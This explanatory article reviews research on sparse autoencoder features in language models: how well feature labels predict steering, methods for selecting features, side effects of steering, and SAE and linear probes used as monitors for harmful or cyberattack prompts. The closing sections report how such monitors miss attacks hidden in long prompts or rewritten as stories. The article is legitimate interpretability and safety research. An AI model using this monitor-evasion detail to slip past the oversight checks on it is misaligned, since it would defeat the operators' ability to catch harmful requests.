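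They then measured how well the two averages agree using Kendall's rank correlation, which looks at every possible pair of SAEs. If both scores favor the same SAE, the pair agrees, and otherwise it disagrees. Ignoring ties, the correlation is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{agreeing pairs} - \text{disagreeing pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Kendall's $\tau$ is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if they are opposite, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For example, suppose three SAEs have label scores of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and steering scores of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.15. Two of the three pairs of SAEs are in the same order on both scores and one is not, so $\tau = (2-1)/3 = 0.33$.

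Wang and colleagues found a $\tau$ of 0.298, almost the same as in this toy example. The share of agreeing pairs is $(1+\tau)/2$, or 65%, which is about 2,600 of the 4,005 pairs. A correlation this strong is very unlikely to arise by chance ($p = 0.0002$). The 95% interval for $\tau$ is 0.16 to 0.42, which means that between 58% and 71% of pairs agree.

The correlation varies with sparsity:

| Active features per token (approx.) | Kendall correlation | 95% interval | Pairs that agree |
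|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.16 to 0.87 | 77% |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.00 to 0.63 | 68% |
| 160 | 0.18 | −0.25 to 0.55 | 59% |
| 320 | 0.18 | −0.16 to 0.52 | 59% |
| 520 | −0.22 | −0.59 to 0.16 | 39% |
| 820 | −0.05 | −0.44 to 0.38 | 48% |

The label score seems to be a useful guide to steering for the sparsest SAEs but not for the densest. But the intervals are wide because each row has only 15 SAEs. Those 15 also come from three language models, so some of the 0.54 may reflect differences between the models rather than between the SAEs.

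The label test also changes as SAEs get denser. With 820 of 16,384 features active per token, the average feature is active on 5% of tokens. If that activity were spread evenly, about two-thirds of random 21-token passages would contain at least one active token, compared with 6% for the sparsest SAEs. The true figures are probably lower, because real activity comes in clusters and the test ignores very faint activity. But many of the "random" passages for a dense SAE could still activate the feature, and a judge who correctly calls them unrelated to the label would lose points.

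Two other aspects of the study affect the overall correlation, one raising it and the other lowering it. The first is that the steering judge looks for whatever the label describes, so a bad label lowers both scores even if the feature has a strong and consistent effect. Some labels would be hard to steer toward in any case, such as "technical or numerical concepts in a variety of contexts". It's not clear what a pasta recipe would need to contain to match that label.

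The other is noise, which lowers the correlation. Each SAE's steering score averages 500 replies, and each reply scores either 0 or at least 1. So a typical average for the Gemma 2 2B SAEs, 0.133, has a standard error of at least 0.015 if the replies are independent. The averages for the five designs on that model range only from 0.117 to 0.142, so many pairs of SAEs are too close for this test to rank reliably.

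Other measures of SAEs also correlate weakly with each other. Chanin compared how different SAEBench measures rank the same SAEs, using Spearman's correlation, another measure of agreement between rankings. The average was 0.44 for four very different SAEs and 0.08 for four similar ones. For data with a normal distribution, the Kendall correlation of 0.30 between label scores and steering scores corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.43, which is roughly the agreement among SAEBench's own measures when the SAEs are very different.

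### Delta Token Confidence

Many features barely steer at all, and Wang and colleagues suspected that these were obscuring the relationship. They therefore looked for a cheap way to find the features that do steer. Their method, Delta Token Confidence, turns up one feature and measures how much the model's confidence in its next token changes. For next-token probabilities $p$, let $I_k(p)$ be the $k$ most likely tokens. Then

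$$C_k(p) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in I_k(p)} \log p_j, \qquad \Delta C_k = C_k(p_{\text{int}}) - C_k(p_{\text{base}})$$

Here $p_{\text{base}}$ comes from the normal model and $p_{\text{int}}$ from the model with the feature turned up. Despite the name, a lower $C_k$ means more confidence. Wang and colleagues used $k = 1$, so only the most likely token counts, and measured the change after the neutral opening "From my experience,". If turning up the feature raises the top token's probability from 0.20 to 0.60, $\Delta C_1 = \log(0.20/0.60) = -1.10$. If the probability falls to 0.05 instead, $\Delta C_1 = \log(0.20/0.05) = 1.39$.

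The measure doesn't depend on the feature's label or on which token is most likely, so a feature that makes "ambulance" 60% likely gets the same value as one that makes a comma 60% likely. It therefore identifies features with a large effect, whether or not that effect fits the label. The main alternative, Arad and colleagues' output score, does measure whether words associated with the feature become more likely.

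For each SAE, Wang and colleagues ranked the features by $\Delta C_1$, formed several sets from the two extremes, and ran AxBench on each set. They kept the set that steered best. The average steering scores were:

| Features used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by Delta Token Confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

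Selecting by Delta Token Confidence at least doubled the steering score on all three models. Its improvements over the output score were 41%, 37% and 13%, which average 30% and do not match the headline claim of 52.52%.

The 52.52 is a difference in percentage points, averaged over three models. On Gemma 2 2B, the output score improved on the unselected features by about 75% and Delta Token Confidence by about 146%, a gap of 71 points. The gaps on the other two models are 62 and 24 points. The version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR still presents 52.52 as a percentage improvement over the output score. It also describes the method as consistently better across SAE designs, although the output score did better in three of the 15 combinations of model and design. For Gated SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, one of those three, the results were 0.389 for the output score and 0.143 for Delta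 Token Confidence.

Keeping the best of several sets also inflates the result, especially because some sets contained only one feature. If one feature in ten has a steering score of 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.10. But someone who draws ten features at random and keeps the best will get a 1 about 65% of the time, without any method for predicting which features steer. The right control would draw random sets of the same sizes and also keep the best.

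### The correlation that vanished

Wang and colleagues report that the link between labels and steering disappears when they select the strongest features. The evidence for this changed between versions of the paper. In the preprint, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) reported a correlation of −0.069 between the label score and the percentage gain from selection. A percentage gain depends heavily on the starting point. If selection takes one SAE from 0.10 to 0.30 and another from 0.20 to 0.40, the first gains 200% and the second 100%, although the second steers better both before and after. A correlation with the gain therefore doesn't show whether SAEs with better labels steer better.

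The ICLR version instead uses the steering score after selection, which is the relevant comparison. The correlation falls from the original 0.298 to 0.08 (95% interval −0.06 to 0.22), so about 54% of pairs agree.

However, the two scores now describe different features. The label score is still the average for the 100 random features, while the steering score comes from the selected set. The result shows that an SAE's average label score is a weak predictor of how well its best steering features work. Wang and colleagues also claim that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective steering features. To establish that, they would have to compare those features' own label scores with their steering scores.

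### Whole SAEs and single features

The original correlation of 0.298 has a similar limit, because it compares averages for whole SAEs. Someone choosing a feature to steer with usually has one SAE and wants to know whether its better-labeled features are the better choice. The answer could be yes even if the averages point the other way, as in this invented example:

| | Label score | Steering score |
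|---|---|---|
| SAE A, feature 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| SAE A, feature 2 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| **SAE A, average** | **0.80** | **0.20** |
| SAE B, feature 1 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| SAE B, feature 2 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| **SAE B, average** | **0.90** | **0.10** |

Within each SAE, the feature with the better label steers better. Yet SAE B has the better labels on average and the worse steering.

Wang and colleagues' experiment produced the data a direct test would need, since 100 features in each of 90 SAEs received both a label score and a steering score. The scores for single features are noisy because each label score depends on only 14 passages and each steering score on five replies, but having 9,000 features would make up for much of that noise.

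The closest evidence comes from experiments that keep the SAE fixed and vary the method for choosing features. In AxBench, choosing the features that best detect each concept did not improve steering. Jørgensen and Hansen got a different result with features in Gemma 2 9B that they matched to Stack Exchange tags. On several of the site's forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though not as well as prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen also filtered their features by output score, but dropping that filter made only a modest difference, so choosing features by how well they detect a topic was enough to find ones that steer.

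Part of the improvement came from picking different features rather than from better wording. Jørgensen and Hansen's chosen features still steered better than randomly chosen ones when both used the original Neuronpedia labels. Another part may come from easier concepts, because prompting also scored higher on the Stack Exchange topics than on Neuronpedia's labels.

Jørgensen and Hansen also found that sparse and dense SAEs steered about equally well. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' results, although Jørgensen and Hansen present it as a contrast. Wang and colleagues found that label scores are a better guide to steering among sparse SAEs than among dense ones, which can be true even if sparse SAEs don't steer better.

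The disagreement with AxBench may come from how each study chose its concepts. Wu and colleagues had to find a feature for every one of their 500 concepts, many of which were narrow patterns of words. Jørgensen and Hansen could keep only the 50 best matches from each forum, and their concepts were topics such as baseball. Good detection may be a reasonable guide to steering when people can pick from the topics an SAE represents well, but a poor guide when they need a particular concept.

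## Why can a feature recognize a concept without producing it?

Training an SAE doesn't ensure that a feature's direction will cause later layers to produce text about the concept that activates the feature. Some features mainly record information about recent input. Others change the model's output, but the effect depends on the prompt or extends to topics that the feature's label doesn't mention.

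### Input features and output features

Arad and colleagues use one score for how closely a feature follows what the model reads and another for how strongly it affects what the model writes. Both scores start from a list of 20 tokens associated with the feature's direction $d_i$. To get the list, they treat the direction as if it were the model's final activation and convert it to logits:

$$\ell_i = \text{the 20 highest-scoring tokens in } W_U^{\top}\,\mathrm{LN}(d_i)$$

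Here $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the last activation into logits, and LN is the rescaling step before it. This method, known as the logit lens, skips every layer between the SAE and the output, so the list shows which words the direction would promote if no later layer altered it.

For the input score, Arad and colleagues take between 20 and 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature and note the token with the strongest activation in each. The score is the share of these tokens, $T$, that are on the list:

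$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell_i\}|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they run the model on the neutral opening "In my experience," with and without a large boost to the feature. In each run, they find the listed token that the model ranks highest, and record its rank $r$ and probability $p$. With a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, the score is

$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{base}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

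The first factor is close to 1 unless the token ranks very low, so the output score is roughly the gain in the token's probability. If steering raises a listed token's probability from almost 0% to 60%, the score is about 0.6.

A feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 has a list of variants of "primary". Its input score is 0.822, so the token that activates it most is usually on the list, but its output score is only 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues steered with it at a moderate strength, the model continued "She saw a" with an ordinary sentence about a teacher. At a high strength, it mostly repeated the word "school". The later layers seem to have predicted what usually follows "primary", as if that had been the previous word.

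The hair-related feature from the earlier steering example, in layer 22, has the opposite profile, with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808. Its list consists of words for hair, but hair words are never the tokens that activate it most. This is probably because the feature helps the model produce the word "hair", so it is active just before the word rather than on it.

These profiles are typical of features at those depths. Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, features tend to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reverses. Features in between score low on both, perhaps because they do intermediate work. The low scores may also reflect a limit of the scoring method, which only covers concepts that a short list of tokens can express. A feature for deception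 could score low on both because deceptive text need not contain any particular words.

A few features score high on both, and steering with them tends to produce words that usually appear with the feature's top token instead of the token itself. For example, steering with a feature whose top token is "contact" made the model write "lenses" over and over.

Arad and colleagues' own measure of steering success counts how many of 20 listed tokens appear in each generated text. The average rose from between 0.5 and 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4 when they kept only features with output scores above 0.9, while keeping random sets of the same size made no significant difference. But the output score uses the same 20 tokens, and a feature that promotes them after one neutral prompt will probably promote them after others, whether or not they express the labeled concept. AxBench is a more independent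 test, because a language model judges whether the reply includes the labeled concept. The table gives AxBench steering scores for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
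| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over Wu and colleagues' figures. In Arad and colleagues' own runs, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. Most of the improvement at layer 31 came from rerunning the benchmark, and they attribute the difference between runs to a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge. Filtering may also help less at layer 31 because most features that late in the model already act on the output.

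The filtered average also covers fewer concepts than the average for prompting. Filtering doesn't help someone who needs a concept whose feature fails the filter. Jørgensen and Hansen found that the filter isn't always needed.

### Why activation data can't settle a feature's effect

Researchers often choose features to edit by finding ones whose activity correlates with the behavior they want to change. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that such correlations don't generally determine what an edit will do, however much text researchers collect.

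Suppose two numbers in an activation are always equal in natural text, and the output depends only on the second. The first number predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone does nothing. In another model, the output might depend only on the first number. The two models would behave identically on natural text, so no statistic calculated from that text could distinguish them, but editing one number without changing the other could.

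Guo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a case they picked after their main analysis. Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a statistical method ranked as most important barely changed this probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%, even though this altered the activations only a quarter as much.

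The missing information is available from the model's gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes with each number in the activation. If $F$ is the output and an edit adds $\Delta$ to the activation, the estimated effect averaged over prompts is

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta^{\top}\nabla F\right]$$

Guo and colleagues tested this estimate on four models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B. For single-feature ablations that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely 91% to 97% of the time, compared with 17% to 35% for linear probes. The probes did worse than chance partly because they used only the last token, so they predicted no change for features that were inactive there, and these predictions were counted as wrong. Probes that averaged over all tokens avoided most of this problem but still overstated the effects.

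The gradient was also better for choosing features. Across the four models, Guo and colleagues checked how often each method ranked the feature with the largest steering effect first in 28 groups of candidates. The gradient did so in 16 groups, the statistical method in 3 and the probe in 1.

A gradient describes the effect of small changes, so it becomes less accurate as edits get stronger. At five times a feature's maximum recorded activation, the estimate was very inaccurate for most features. The gradient can narrow down the candidates with little compute, but a researcher who plans to steer strongly still has to test them at full strength. Because the estimate covers only the probability of one answer, it also doesn't show whether the feature's wider effect matches its label.

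### Effects that change with the prompt

Steering usually relies on a feature pushing the output in a similar direction in every prompt. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested whether features do this, using a method they call Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis:

1. Collect prompts in which the feature is active.
2. For each prompt $c$, run the later layers from the SAE's reconstruction, then run them again with the feature removed from the reconstruction.
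3. Subtract the first set of logits from the second. The difference, $\Delta_c$, has one number for every token in the vocabulary.
4. Divide each difference by its length to get a direction, $v_c$, that ignores the size of the effect.
5. Classify the shape of the cloud that these directions form, provided at least eight prompts gave a usable effect.

The simplest shape is a directed ray, in which the effects all point roughly the same way. The test for it is the average cosine between the directions for different prompts. For $n$ prompts, this is

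$$C_{\text{ray}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{c \neq c'} v_c \cdot v_{c'}$$

Suppose feature 812, the invented "medical emergency" feature, is active in four prompts. If removing it lowers only the logit for "ambulance" in all four, $C_{\text{ray}}$ is 1. If removing it lowers only a different word's logit in each, $C_{\text{ray}}$ is 0. If removing it lowers the logit for "ambulance" in two prompts and raises it in the other two, $C_{\text{ray}}$ is −0.33, even though all the effects lie on one line. The method therefore also checks for a line with effects in both directions, several separate directions, or a space of a few dimensions. It classifies a cloud that fits none of these as diffuse or assigns it no shape.

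Hoang and colleagues expected the shape to depend on what a feature does. They call a feature value-like if it is tied to a piece of information, such as the country a city is in, and pointer-like if it supports an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as finding an earlier copy of a phrase and repeating the word that followed it. A copying feature has to promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so it could perform the same operation every time without having a fixed effect on the logits.

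The value-like features came from a test that edits the country associated with a city. The pointer-like features were those active in at least 90% of the examples in one of four tasks, such as copying random words or applying made-up rules. Another task was translation, which combines an instruction in the prompt with words learned in training. The table adds up the results for three SAEs trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, leaving out features with too few usable effects. A feature selected in more than one task counts once for each.

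| Shape of the effects | Value-like | Pointer-like |
|---|---|---|
| One shared direction | 25 (0.2%) | 3 (1.3%) |
| A few dimensions | 2,032 (19.1%) | 3 (1.3%) |
| One line in both directions, or several separate directions | 26 (0.2%) | 0 |
| Diffuse | 2,589 (24.4%) | 74 (31.0%) |
| No shape identified | 5,960 (56.1%) | 159 (66.5%) |
| **Total** | **10,632** | **239** |

Almost no features of either kind had a single shared direction. But about a fifth of the value-like features had effects with some low-dimensional structure, compared with almost none of the pointer-like ones.

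Pointer-like features can still matter a great deal to the model. In one of the four tasks, the model must recognize certain trigger words and give the label that the prompt attached to them. When Hoang and colleagues removed nine of these features together, accuracy on examples the model had answered correctly fell from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features with similar activity left accuracy at 93.6% on average. So the nine features are important for the task, but turning any of them up wouldn't necessarily push the model toward a particular answer.

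The rarity of directed rays is imperfect evidence against steering. The method compares changes across the whole vocabulary, so a feature could reliably promote "ambulance" and still get a low $C_{\text{ray}}$ if its effects on other words varied. It also measures the effect of removing a feature, which is often a much smaller edit than steering. And layer 12 is near the middle of the model, where Arad and colleagues found that features tend to have low output scores. Features in later layers might have more consistent effects.

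The value-like group is also very broad. For one of the SAEs, the test selected 12,900 of about 65,000 features for changing a city's country, and many of these probably have little to do with countries.

### Effects that change with strength

A feature can also have different effects at different strengths. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model. The feature is labeled "AI self-disclaimer", based on the passages that activate it most. Without steering, the model included a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. When the researchers turned the feature up moderately, the model tended to replace the disclaimer with the voice of a contemplative philosopher. When they doubled that strength, the disclaimers disappeared.

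A test at only one strength would have missed this change. But the philosopher's voice was fully coherent in only a minority of the replies. Turning down a disclaimer feature in Gemma 2 2B produced a similar but cleaner switch, making the model speak as a collective "we". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then screened the 50 top-ranked Qwen features and found no other coherent switch. They think this was because the text had already broken down at the strengths where the voice changed, so the screen doesn't measure how common such switches are.

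The choice of coherence check also matters, because some replies passed the standard checks for loops and abnormal length even though their variety of words had fallen to a third of normal.

### Effects that the label doesn't mention

Steering that produces the expected concept can also change other behavior. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), an early quantitative test of this problem, steered Claude 3 Sonnet with each of 29 features, most of them related to social bias or politics, using factors from −20 to 20. It measured general ability with two sets of knowledge questions and social bias with BBQ, a benchmark that covers nine kinds of bias. It also gave the model multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration.

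Steering factors between −5 and 5 had relatively little effect on general ability for any of the 29 features, but accuracy fell sharply beyond that range. *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus, 2024) gives an example with a feature labeled "gender bias awareness". The model had to complete a sentence that began with someone asking a nurse a question. At a factor of 5, it completed the sentence and added a comment about gender in nursing. At 12, it ignored the nurse and talked about women in elementary teaching.

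Within the usable range, some features had the effects their labels suggest. Moving the "pro-life" feature from −5 to 5 raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%. But it also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, even though the feature doesn't appear to activate on text about immigration. A feature for immigrants taking jobs from native workers raised the anti-immigration share by only 3.9%. The "gender bias awareness" feature raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%.

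The label came from the topic of the texts that activate the feature, so the increase in gender bias doesn't contradict the label, though it may seem to. Text about gender bias can criticize, describe or express it, so the topic doesn't show whether turning the feature up will make the model more or less biased.

The wider effects also don't necessarily mean that the features are imprecise. Durmus also gave the model written opinions to adopt. It chose anti-immigration answers 16.3% of the time when told to be generally in favor of abortion rights, and 51.5% when told to be generally against abortion. The model may have learned that these opinions often go together, in which case a precise feature for one would still affect the other. The association isn't simple, though, because a prompt strongly in favor of abortion rights led to anti-immigration answers 40.9% of the time.

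Anthropic estimated the model's answers from ten samples per question, so changes as small as 3.9% are uncertain. Anthropic also steered the model while it was reading the question, which could have changed how it understood the question as well as how it answered. However, a "multiple perspectives" feature reduced bias scores across all nine categories without lowering accuracy on BBQ.

More recent work tries to predict the side effects of steering a feature before steering it. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measured two kinds for 300 features in each of four models. Instability is how much the direction of the logit change varies between texts. Collateral spread is the number of features in a later layer that change noticeably, relative to the size of the logit change. A simple statistical model then predicted both from measurements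 that don't require steering, such as how close a feature's direction is to others and which features tend to be active together.

These predictions were more accurate than ones based only on how often or how strongly a feature activates. Crowding among directions was the most informative measurement in GPT-2 small, while in Pythia-70M a feature's direct effect on the logits best predicted collateral spread. In GPT-2, the features predicted to steer cleanly were more stable and had less collateral spread. In Pythia, they were reliably better only on stability, and in Llama 3.1 8B only on collateral spread.

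Gemma 2 2B gave the weakest results, possibly because Duan used a steering strength of 1 for every model. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured an average activation length of 772 in a later layer of Gemma, compared with 35 in Llama. Adding a steering vector of the same length would therefore change Gemma's activations much less, relative to their size.

Crowding matters because adding one direction to an activation also moves it along every other direction that isn't at a right angle to the first. If two directions have a cosine of 0.5, a push of 10 along one is also a push of 5 along the other. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) uses crowding to predict how much steering strength is needed. In its illustration, steering a feature with many close neighbors reaches a set refusal threshold at a much lower strength than steering an isolated one.

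### Concepts spread over several features

A single feature may also fail to produce a concept because it represents only part of the concept. SAEs often split a broad concept into several narrower features with similar directions. The feature that best detects the concept in a particular dataset might then be one of several that would help steer the model toward it.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) studied methods that steer with many features at once. These methods rank features by how differently they behave on examples with and without the desired behavior, then use the top $k$. For most methods, success rose quickly as $k$ increased, then leveled off or fell. Liu and colleagues also tested 32 sets that kept the top 50 features but replaced the next 50 with a random selection from ranks 50 to 150. Some of these sets steered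 better than the original top 100. A few might have done so by luck, but the result suggests that the ranking doesn't precisely identify which features steer best.

The proposed solution is to include features whose directions are close to those of the top-ranked ones, giving less weight to less similar neighbors. This raised the average success rate in all 24 combinations of two models, four ranking methods and three tasks, but 19 of the 24 gains were below two percentage points, and the largest was 4.5 points. Splitting therefore seems to explain some of the missing steering effect, but probably not most of it.

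Features with quite different directions can also work together. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered against three nearly unrelated Qwen features, labeled as philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and car-repair instructions intact. With all three suppressed, the model often kept the sentence structure of a recipe but replaced the content with placeholder words.

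A strict test for placeholder text flagged 7 of 72 replies when the three features were suppressed together. Random directions that changed the activations by the same amount produced 6 such replies in 2,400, so the size of the edit doesn't explain the damage. The features' labels don't suggest that the model needs them to write a recipe.

### The same feature in another SAE

Training an SAE again from a different random starting point, or seed, produces a different set of features. Researchers often match features between two SAEs by pairing those with the most similar directions. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tests whether removing a feature has the same effect as removing its match. The experiments use DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn images into vectors, so they measure changes in those vectors rather than in text.

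If removing the first feature changes the output by $\delta$ and removing its match changes it by $\delta'$, the error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2}$$

The sums run over a set of test images. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, so the difference between the two effects is at most half the size of the first effect. In three settings with different models, layers and SAE sizes, 12%, 41% and 70% of the matched pairs passed. No pairs passed when the second SAE had random directions.

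Two features with similar directions can have matching effects only if they also activate in the same places and at similar strengths. One check kept every direction in an SAE but reassigned the encoder's weights among the features, so that each direction became active on different parts of the images. All 640 pairs had identical directions, but none passed.

The amount each feature adds at the edited layer accounts for all of these. Let $c$ be the cosine between the two directions, $\rho$ the cosine between their strengths across the images, and $r$ the ratio of their overall strengths. The error at the edited layer is then

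$$\epsilon_{\text{layer}} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

If the directions are nearly identical ($c = 0.98$) and the overall strengths are equal ($r = 1$), but the features are often active in different places ($\rho = 0.5$), the error is 1.02, about four times the limit of 0.25. Applying the same limit to this error predicted the result of the full test for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, without running any later layers.

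A few pairs of features agreed at the edited layer but had different effects on the output. One pair did so on three separate sets of images, with an error of 0.178 at the layer and 0.451 at the output. The later layers had amplified a small difference between the two features.

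## Do features forecast a model's outputs better than simpler measures?

A feature may still be useful as a warning even if editing it has little effect on the model's output. The hospital in the earlier example could monitor feature 812's activity without editing it. This is worth doing only if the feature predicts better than something simpler, such as a word count or a linear probe on the raw activation, and most studies find that SAE features don't.

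Most of these studies test how well a feature detects a property of the input, not how well it forecasts what the model will do. Suppose a patient tells a chatbot that her chest hurts and her arm is numb. The message describes an emergency, but the chatbot may fail to recognize it and not tell her to call an ambulance. If the chatbot often makes this mistake, even a perfect emergency detector would forecast its advice poorly.

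In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained probes to detect whether an AI agent needs an external tool, such as a financial database, for its next step. They based the training labels on the correct next action, regardless of what the model would have done. In one test, GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, failed to call a tool on 34% of the steps that needed one. In about three-quarters of those cases, the probe indicated that a tool was needed. This makes the probe useful for catching missed calls, but each time it caught one, it would have been wrong as a forecast of the model's next action.

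### Detecting known concepts

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. All of the tasks involve classifying the input rather than predicting the model's output. They probed Gemma 2 9B's activation at the last token of each text.

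Kantamneni and colleagues built an SAE probe by selecting the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between positive and negative training examples. They then fitted a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, to those features. They compared the probe with five ordinary methods applied to the raw activation, including logistic regression, nearest neighbors and a small neural network.

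SAEs had a plausible advantage when the training data was poor. A probe trained on thousands of raw activations can easily fit chance patterns in a small dataset or errors in a mislabeled one. If a single SAE feature already represents the concept, a probe on that feature has much less to learn.

Kantamneni and colleagues imitated someone who tries every available method, keeps the one with the best AUROC on validation data, and then measures it on separate test data. They did this once with only the ordinary methods and once with SAE probes added. Choosing on validation data avoids the common mistake of trying many SAEs and reporting whichever happened to do best on the test data. When the labels were noisy or the test texts had changed, the validation data was no longer a reliable guide, so they compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

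| Condition | What changed | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 training examples, balanced classes | Chosen for 14 of 113 tasks; slightly lower average |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average improvement |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | No average improvement |
| Label noise | Up to half the training labels flipped | No average improvement |
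| Covariate shift | Test texts translated or otherwise altered, on 8 tasks | Worse than logistic regression |

An SAE feature labeled as mentions of living rooms failed in one of the altered tasks, which was to detect the phrase "living room" in French texts. Its AUROC was 0.99 in English but fell to 0.64 in French, because the feature was not active on the French phrase at all. It responded mainly to the English words rather than to the meaning its label described.

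The result depends partly on how the probes combine information from different tokens. An earlier Anthropic test found a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their tasks, the share on which the SAE probe beat the ordinary last-token probe rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probe still used only the last token. When they added a version of it that learned how to weight all the tokens, and chose between the two versions of each type of probe, the SAE probe's share fell to 8.7%.

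Weak baselines don't explain every favorable result for SAEs. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the studies also differ in how they choose features and which classifier they train, so positive and negative findings can both be correct. A fair test would fix the model, layer, data and tuning budget, and vary the feature selection method and the classifier one at a time.

### Detecting harmful intent

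Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on recognizing harmful requests disguised in unfamiliar ways because they expected SAEs to do well at this task. They reasoned that a probe restricted to a few meaningful features would have less opportunity to learn irrelevant patterns.

The training data combined harmful and harmless requests. Some of the harmful ones used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Some of the harmless ones looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous-sounding text. The final test used different datasets and different jailbreaks. A harmful request was labeled harmful even if the model complied, so this too tests how well a method classifies the input rather than how well it predicts the output.

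A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B's activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar test data. No single SAE feature fit even the training data well. Probes using several features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but noticeably worse on new ones, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

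Part of the reason is that the SAE loses information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, its AUROC was only 0.002 lower on familiar test prompts but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. Harmful intent may also not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE might not isolate it.

After these results and similar ones from other groups, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority, but it didn't conclude that SAEs are useless. Inspecting SAE features had revealed that only the harmless set in the training data contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. Smith and colleagues fixed this flaw before the main comparison, so the linear probe's excellent score is partly due to the SAE.

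### A case where SAE probes did better

In *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, the interpretability company Goodfire reports the opposite result for an AI agent at Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. The probes detected names, addresses and other personal information in users' messages, which is again a property of the input. For privacy reasons, they had to be trained on synthetic messages and then used on real ones. SAE probes missed less personal information in the real messages than probes on raw activations did, and Rakuten put the SAE probes into use.

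Several things could explain the SAE probes' advantage. The messages were in Japanese as well as English, the SAE had fewer features relative to the size of the activation than most SAEs do, and the probes had to classify individual tokens instead of whole prompts. Language seems to matter, since the SAE probes had no advantage in a separate test on English-only data.

A small text classifier that Goodfire had fine-tuned for the task found as many exact matches as the SAE probe, and more items when partial matches also counted. The argument for probes was that a company can add new ones cheaply without retraining the classifier.

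### Probes as production monitors

Ordinary probes are also used in production. They need very little extra computation because the model already computes the activations they read. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that check whether prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash ask for help with a cyberattack. None of these probes uses an SAE. The work informed the monitors that Google now runs on Gemini.

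Changes in prompt length were the hardest to handle. The simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose a 100-token attack sits inside 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, and each attack token scores 10 while each code token scores −1. The attack alone averages 10, but with the code included the average is −0.999, almost the same as for harmless code. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected instead computes a weighted average in every ten-token window and uses the highest one, so the surrounding code can't dilute the attack's score.

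The table shows error rates for some of the classifiers. The rewritten attacks are ones that another Gemini model had turned into stories.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long-prompt attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 14.2% | 13.6% |
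| Attention probe, learned weights for all tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
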